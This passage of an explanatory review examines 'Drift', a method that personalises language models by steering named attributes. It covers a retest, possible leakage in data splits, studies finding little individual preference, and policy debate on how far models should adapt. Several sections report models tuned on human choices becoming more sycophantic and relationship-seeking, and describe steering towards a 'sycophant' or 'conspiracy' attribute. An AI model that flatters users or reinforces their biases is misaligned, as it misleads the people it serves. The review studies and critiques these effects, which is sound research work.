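Kim and colleagues wrote "significantly outperforms" in the preprint, but "comparable" in the 2025 workshop abstract and later in the conference abstract. They did not simply drop the stronger claim, because it still appears in the abstracts for the final paper on the Sogang University and NAVER Labs pages.

The preprint's experiments support the narrow claim that Drift beats standard methods when both have very little data. They fit the stronger wording if "RLHF baselines" means PPO and DPO with 100 pairs. If "standard RLHF" means training on a full-sized dataset, no writing test in the preprint could show that Drift is comparable, and the prediction test treats the fully trained reward model as an upper bound.

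### The retest

*EXACT* tested Drift on ten randomly chosen PRISM users with about 20 pairs each, and on ten people from Summarize from Human Feedback, a dataset in which annotators chose the better of two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post. It used 80% of each person's pairs for fitting and the rest for testing, and repeated the procedure three times with new users. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent. "History prompt" means the large model simply read the user's past choices before the new question.

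| Data | Method | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | History prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| PRISM | Reward model for each user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| PRISM | Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| PRISM | EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Summaries | History prompt | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Summaries | Reward model for each user | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Summaries | Drift | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
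| Summaries | EXACT | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

On PRISM, Drift again beat reward models trained on one user's data, consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. But it beat the history prompt by only one to two points, and on summaries with Gemma it scored more than five points lower than that prompt. Drift scored 56% to 61% on PRISM, about the same as GPT-4 using self-descriptions and Lee and colleagues' pooled reward model using no personal information, although those tests used different users and pairs.

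The drop from user1008's 70% could be because each fit used about 16 pairs instead of 40 or 50 and the users were ordinary participants, so it doesn't necessarily mean the retest was unfair to Drift. Steering was also weaker, with β at 1.0 instead of 0.5. If predictions depend only on the attribute weights, this shouldn't affect them, because β scales both answers' scores equally and can't change which is higher.

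Small differences in the PRISM rows mean little. Each run tests ten users on four pairs each, and the resulting 120 pairs across all runs give a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Chance alone should make a 40-pair run's average vary by seven or eight points from one group of users to the next. *EXACT* reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.0 points across its three PRISM runs, which is hard to reconcile with such small test sets.

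The retest also compared generated summaries. For 15 posts from each of ten users, Gemini 3 Flash used the user's past choices to judge which summary suited them better. Against the unsteered model, Drift won 66% to 69% of comparisons, the per-user reward model won 64% to 71%, and EXACT won 72% to 78%. So Drift did at least as well as in its own writing test, although the retest used weaker steering and a judge from another company.

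But these wins may not come from matching each user's preferences. With Gemma, the per-user reward model predicted only 54% of choices on summaries, yet steering with it won 67% of comparisons. A method can apparently win the judge's preference without predicting the user's choices well, perhaps by producing summaries that most readers would like better. The natural control would be to steer with another user's weights and see whether the win rate drops, but neither Kim and colleagues nor *EXACT* ran it.

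### Do preferences change with the topic?

*EXACT* attributes Drift's weakness to its use of a single profile for each user. A person may want a playful answer about a holiday and a dry one about a tax form, but these preferences cancel out when Drift adds them into one profile. The argument draws on the view from psychology research that people construct their preferences in context instead of recalling existing ones.

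The remedy keeps Drift's attributes but stores them by prompt. For each past choice, EXACT looks for three attribute names that, when added to the user's prompt, do most to make the preferred answer likelier than the rejected one:

$$\max_{A}\;\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A)\big]$$

Here *A* is the set of names, *x* is the prompt, and *y_w* and *y_l* are the preferred and rejected answers. The search adds one name at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. When a new prompt arrives, EXACT finds the most similar old prompt by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and adds that prompt's three attributes to the new one.

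*EXACT*'s advantage over Drift comes entirely from retrieval. When *EXACT* used one fixed set of attributes for all of a user's prompts, its accuracy on summaries fell to between 54% and 57%, slightly below Drift's accuracy with each of the three models.

A theorem in *EXACT* supports the idea only in part. It supposes that a user's prompts cluster around the centres of distinct topics, and compares the average of all *m* past prompts with the centre of topic *j*:

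$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu_{\text{pool}} - \mu_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)$$

The first term is the distance from the average over all topics to the topic in question, and more data does not remove it. The last term is noise, which depends on each topic's share of the prompts (*p*) and the spread within it (Σ), and shrinks as prompts accumulate. Retrieval avoids the error in the first term if topics are far apart and each has enough examples. The theorem concerns only the position of prompts, so it shows how to identify a topic but not whether the user's taste differs between topics.

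The case studies don't settle the question either. In one, a user prefers the longer summary of a post about a break-up but the shorter summary of a post about a father's visit, which *EXACT* presents as a reversal of taste. But the rejected summary of the visit is a jumble of details, including the father's height and a plan to go drinking, and anyone might reject it, whatever length they prefer. With only one pair per topic, we can't tell a change in taste from a difference in quality or a careless choice.

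### Repeated prompts

The largest doubt about EXACT's lead is over how the training and test data were split. *EXACT* notes that PRISM can contain several comparisons for the same prompt, as expected when an opening message has up to four answers. But it shuffles and splits the data by pair rather than by prompt, so the same prompt could appear in both sets. It removes duplicate prompts from the stored training examples but describes no step that keeps test prompts out of them.

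Suppose a prompt yields three pairs, each comparing the best answer with one of the others. If one pair lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Retrieval will then find the identical prompt, along with attributes fitted to favour the answer that the test counts as correct. This would raise accuracy even if the method captured nothing about topics. The summary data also appear to repeat prompts. One user had ten test prompts, which implies about 40 training pairs, but only eight distinct prompts in storage.

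Overlap could help the other methods too, but EXACT would benefit most from an exact copy because it is the only one of the four that looks up the nearest old prompt. The per-user reward models trained on the same repeated answers and still performed near chance on PRISM with two of the three models, so repetition alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Putting all of a prompt's pairs on the same side of the split would show how much of EXACT's lead over Drift remains.

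## How much personal preference there is to serve, and the risks of serving it

Drift can help only if people want different things from an answer and their recorded choices show what each person wants. Two studies from 2026 tested this using methods other than Drift. Both found that people mostly reward the same things in an answer, and that individual differences are small or hard to detect.

### The same people, two years later

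In September 2025, *PRISM-X* brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for PRISM in 2023. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw answers from four unnamed models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Everyone did this four times, on different kinds of topic.

The generic model was an ordinary Llama 8B. The researchers tuned one copy on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants. They tuned another on the same data with a personal component of ten learned vectors placed before each user's prompt. The fourth model, a Llama 8B or 70B, had a description of the user in its system prompt.

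| Model | First choice | Rating compared with generic | Extra weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The prices are what participants said they would pay. Pooled tuning alone produced about three-quarters of the rating gain, and the personal component added the remaining 1.46 points, a statistically significant difference. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the final rankings showed no clear difference between the two tuned models.

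Answer length explains part of the table. First answers averaged 306 characters from the generic model, 355 from the tuned models and 262 from the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being the first choice. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25%. The actual increases were 46% for the personally tuned model and 31% for the pooled model, which has no personal component. When the researchers controlled for length, the personally tuned model kept a significant lead over the generic one, and the pooled model's lead shrank more. This is the best sign in *PRISM-X* that the personal component captured more than a general liking for longer answers. Short answers also explain much of the prompted model's poor showing, and the researchers expect prompts to work better with stronger models.

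The researchers suggest that the gap is small because a pooled model can adapt to the prompt. If people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn that pattern without information about who is asking. Outdated preferences are an unlikely reason, since 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still fitted them.

They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile, and rank the person's four conversations. They compared its rankings with the participants' own using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.22, which means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs of models in the same order as the person did, where guessing would give 50%. The participants' rankings had a τ of 0.57 with their own ratings. Over the whole group,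 GPT-4o's rankings matched the models' popularity almost perfectly, except that it put the pooled model ahead of the personal one.

Drift is meant to tailor answers to one user, but its win rates all come from language models standing in for users. These judges are weak at identifying which answer suits one real person, though they can probably identify which method people prefer on average.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

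Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal preferences in the recorded choices themselves. Their model gives user *u* the reward

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here *e* is a pretrained reward model's vector representation of an answer, and *V* holds a few directions in that vector space. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is the difference between one user's weights and w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero gives all users the same model, so the change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contribute.

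On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 15,000 people in five countries, removing the personal terms changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal terms did not improve accuracy even for users with at least 250 recorded pairs, several times as many as Drift requires. For new users, personal weights fitted to five pairs were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the shared weights alone, and with more pairs they matched the shared weights but did not beat them. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights did no better than those of a randomly chosen other user.

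Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect personal preferences at all by adding artificial ones to PRISM's real answer pairs. They removed any existing preference along one direction, then gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. Accuracy was 0.54 without the artificial preferences and 0.83 with them, so PRISM has enough data per user for the method to find a strong difference in preference.

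The planted difference was easy to find, though. Users differed only in whether they liked or disliked the same thing, so everyone's data helped to locate it. A thousand people who each had a different mild quirk would be much harder to model, and Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

They also found that the released code for LoRe, an earlier method, formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Fixing this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from.

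Another limit is how consistently people choose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalisation can gain at most the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the rate at which a person repeats their own choices. For the five busiest annotators of the Reddit summaries, the dataset that *EXACT* also used to retest Drift, majority vote already matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people probably repeat their own choices at most 90% of the time, which would limit the gain from personalisation to between three and nine percentage points for these annotators.

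### Are Drift's weights personal?

Neither 2026 study tested Drift, and Drift might succeed where they found little. Its attributes measure different things from directions inside a reward model, and because they need no other users' data, they could pick up a taste that few people share. But Drift has no shared term to set aside. The average difference between a user's chosen and rejected answers has three parts:

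$$\bar{\mathbf{d}}_u = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\nu}_u + \text{noise}$$

Here **μ** is what all users have in common, **ν**_u is what sets this user apart, and the noise comes from having few pairs. Drift rescales the total and treats all of it as the user's profile. If **μ** is large, the weights will predict the user's choices well without being specific to the user. For instance, many people probably share user1280's dislike of old-fashioned English and proverbs.

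Kim and colleagues report that profiles differed a lot between PRISM users, but each profile came from a few dozen pairs, so noise alone would make them differ. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose reward model with no information about the users got 59% of held-out PRISM pairs right, and their shared weights got 63%. Drift got 56% to 61% in the retest, which used other users and pairs, so the comparison is rough, but those scores could be explained without personal preferences.

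Predicting one user's held-out choices with another user's weights would show how much of the accuracy is personal. If a user's own weights get 60% right and strangers' weights get 59%, only one percentage point is personal. The test needs almost no extra computation, because the attribute scores already exist and only the weights change. The average of many other users' weights would be a harder baseline to beat, since averaging removes noise. Comparing against it would also show a provider whether separate profiles are worth keeping.

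The preprint reports neither version, and the abstract of Kim and colleagues' final paper mentions no such control. Their six PRISM users would be too few anyway, with a margin of error of around ten points, but PRISM has more than a thousand other participants to draw on. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with volunteers does not answer the question either, because nobody in it judged answers personalised for somebody else.

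### When people reward flattery

*PRISM-X* also shows the risks of training a model on choices. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy (excessive agreement and unwarranted praise), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even after the researchers controlled for length.

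Multiplying each trait's increase by its association with ratings gives a rough estimate of its contribution: about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. If the associations are causal, nearly half of the gain from these three traits came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may harm users in the long run.

These figures include the model tuned on pooled preferences, so the problem comes from learning from people's choices and isn't specific to personalisation. Drift also learns from choices, and its list of attributes includes "sycophant". If a user regularly picks the more flattering of two answers, "sycophant" can get a positive weight, and Drift will then steer every answer towards flattery. Conversation can make the sycophancy worse. In *PRISM-X*, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic reply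 from the other. With simulated users, the models instead became less sycophantic when the user became more sycophantic, so a test without real people could miss the escalation.

The "conspiracy" attribute describes an assistant that enjoys discussing conspiracy theories. Choosing an answer about UFO sightings, as User1280 did, could raise this attribute's weight, whatever the user's reason for choosing it.

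Kim and colleagues reply that a provider can see how strongly each attribute is active and block the harmful ones before the model writes any text. They add that steering token by token can't always produce exactly the filtered output a provider wants, so they also recommend checking finished answers with a safety classifier such as Llama Guard and rejecting the bad ones.

A provider can see Drift's weights, which is an advantage over learned vectors like those in *PRISM-X*, which contain no entry labelled "sycophant". But blocking that label doesn't remove the preference behind it. Choices that favour "sycophant" will probably also count against "critical", whose prompt describes an assistant that enjoys being critical and argumentative. A large negative weight on "critical" steers the model away from disagreeing with the user, and blocking "sycophant" makes room for "critical" among the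 seven attributes Drift keeps. Safety classifiers won't help much, since they detect dangerous or toxic content and a flattering answer usually contains neither. A provider would have to measure sycophancy in the steered answers.

### Costs to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting individual preferences, including a separate reward model for each user, a shared model with a learned representation of each user, and a language model that looks up the user's past choices. Most of their reward models started from Llama 2 7B. They used the Reddit summaries and data from two sets of simulated users. The first set had opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and eight existing reward models supplied the preferences for the second.

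RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Personalising reward models lowered their safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. These scores measure how well reward models judge answers, not how safely a language model writes them.

Drift doesn't retrain the model, so the model can't lose abilities that way, but steering can still disrupt the tokens it would use to begin a refusal or do a calculation. Kim and colleagues ran no safety or reasoning benchmarks, so the size of this effect is unknown. Anyone deploying Drift should run such benchmarks with the profiles that steer most strongly.

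### How far should a model adapt to its user?

Supporters of personalisation can argue that supposedly neutral models already serve somebody's preferences. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which alignment typically rests on the judgments of fewer than 100 people. In one dataset they cite, five contractors supplied half the examples. They argue that people can legitimately disagree about how an assistant should talk and about the values behind what it says, so no single policy will represent everyone. Some users also want personalisation. Among the participants who returned for *PRISM-X*, the share whose written preferences asked for personalised guidance rose from 42.2% to 49.8% in two years.

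Pooling people's preferences can serve some of them badly. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulated populations, majority vote matched one user's choices only 33% of the time, worse than a coin toss. *PRISM-X* is somewhat reassuring, because pooling people who want contradictory things still produced a model that participants preferred to the generic one. But that result is an average over 530 people, so it is weak evidence about the few whose tastes differ most from the rest, who are the people the argument about minorities concerns.

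Kirk and colleagues warn that a model that adapts too well to its user could reinforce the user's biases, narrow the information they see and reduce them to a profile. It could also deepen polarisation across a society, as they believe personalised news and social media feeds have done. Some of this harm would fall on people who never chose the personalised model, so the user's consent isn't enough to justify it. Kirk and colleagues argued by analogy in 2023, before personalised chatbots were in wide use, and their argument doesn't show how large the effect would be.

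The risk depends largely on what the model adapts to. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences about style, such as length and formality, from values and ideology. Drift's list includes both. The echo-chamber objection applies fully to "individualistic", "meritocratic" or "conspiracy", but hardly to style, since nobody else is worse off if one user gets short, informal answers. A provider could reasonably personalise style but not values or ideology.

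Even for style and tone, people sometimes choose what they would not endorse on reflection. Someone might pick the flattering answer every time and still say they want honest criticism. Training on many users' pooled choices has this problem too, but users who reward candour can offset those who reward flattery. A personal profile has no other users' choices to offset that person's own. Different measures of preference can also disagree. In *PRISM-X*, the model that participants said they liked best was the one they turned to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

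Somebody has to decide which preferences to serve, and a provider that overrules users' choices in the name of their better judgment could be called paternalistic. Named weights offer a middle course, because a provider could show users their profile and let them delete what they don't endorse. Someone who finds a positive weight on "sycophant", for example, could remove it. This would work only if the labels describe accurately what the attributes do, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether users recognise themselves in their profiles.

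Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits. The first is national or international rules, which neither companies nor users can change. Providers may then add their own restrictions and requirements, and users adjust the model within those limits. In Drift, the first two tiers would govern which attributes appear on the list and how strong the steering may be, and the user's weights would belong to the third. Since a permitted attribute can substitute for a forbidden one, as "critical" can for "sycophant", the rules would have to cover the model's answers as well as the list.

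Participants in *PRISM-X* preferred systems that learn what they like from deliberate input rather than passive inference. On a 100-point scale combining usefulness, comfort and sense of control, they rated deliberate methods 74.2 on average and passive ones 52.5. Stating preferences and rating answers scored highest, chat history fell in the middle, and psychological characteristics and physiological responses scored lowest. Drift learns from deliberate choices, a kind of input people accept. But a profile that marks someone as hedonistic or drawn to conspiracy theories comes close to the psychological profiling that participants liked least. Limiting the profile to style and tone would avoid most of this problem.
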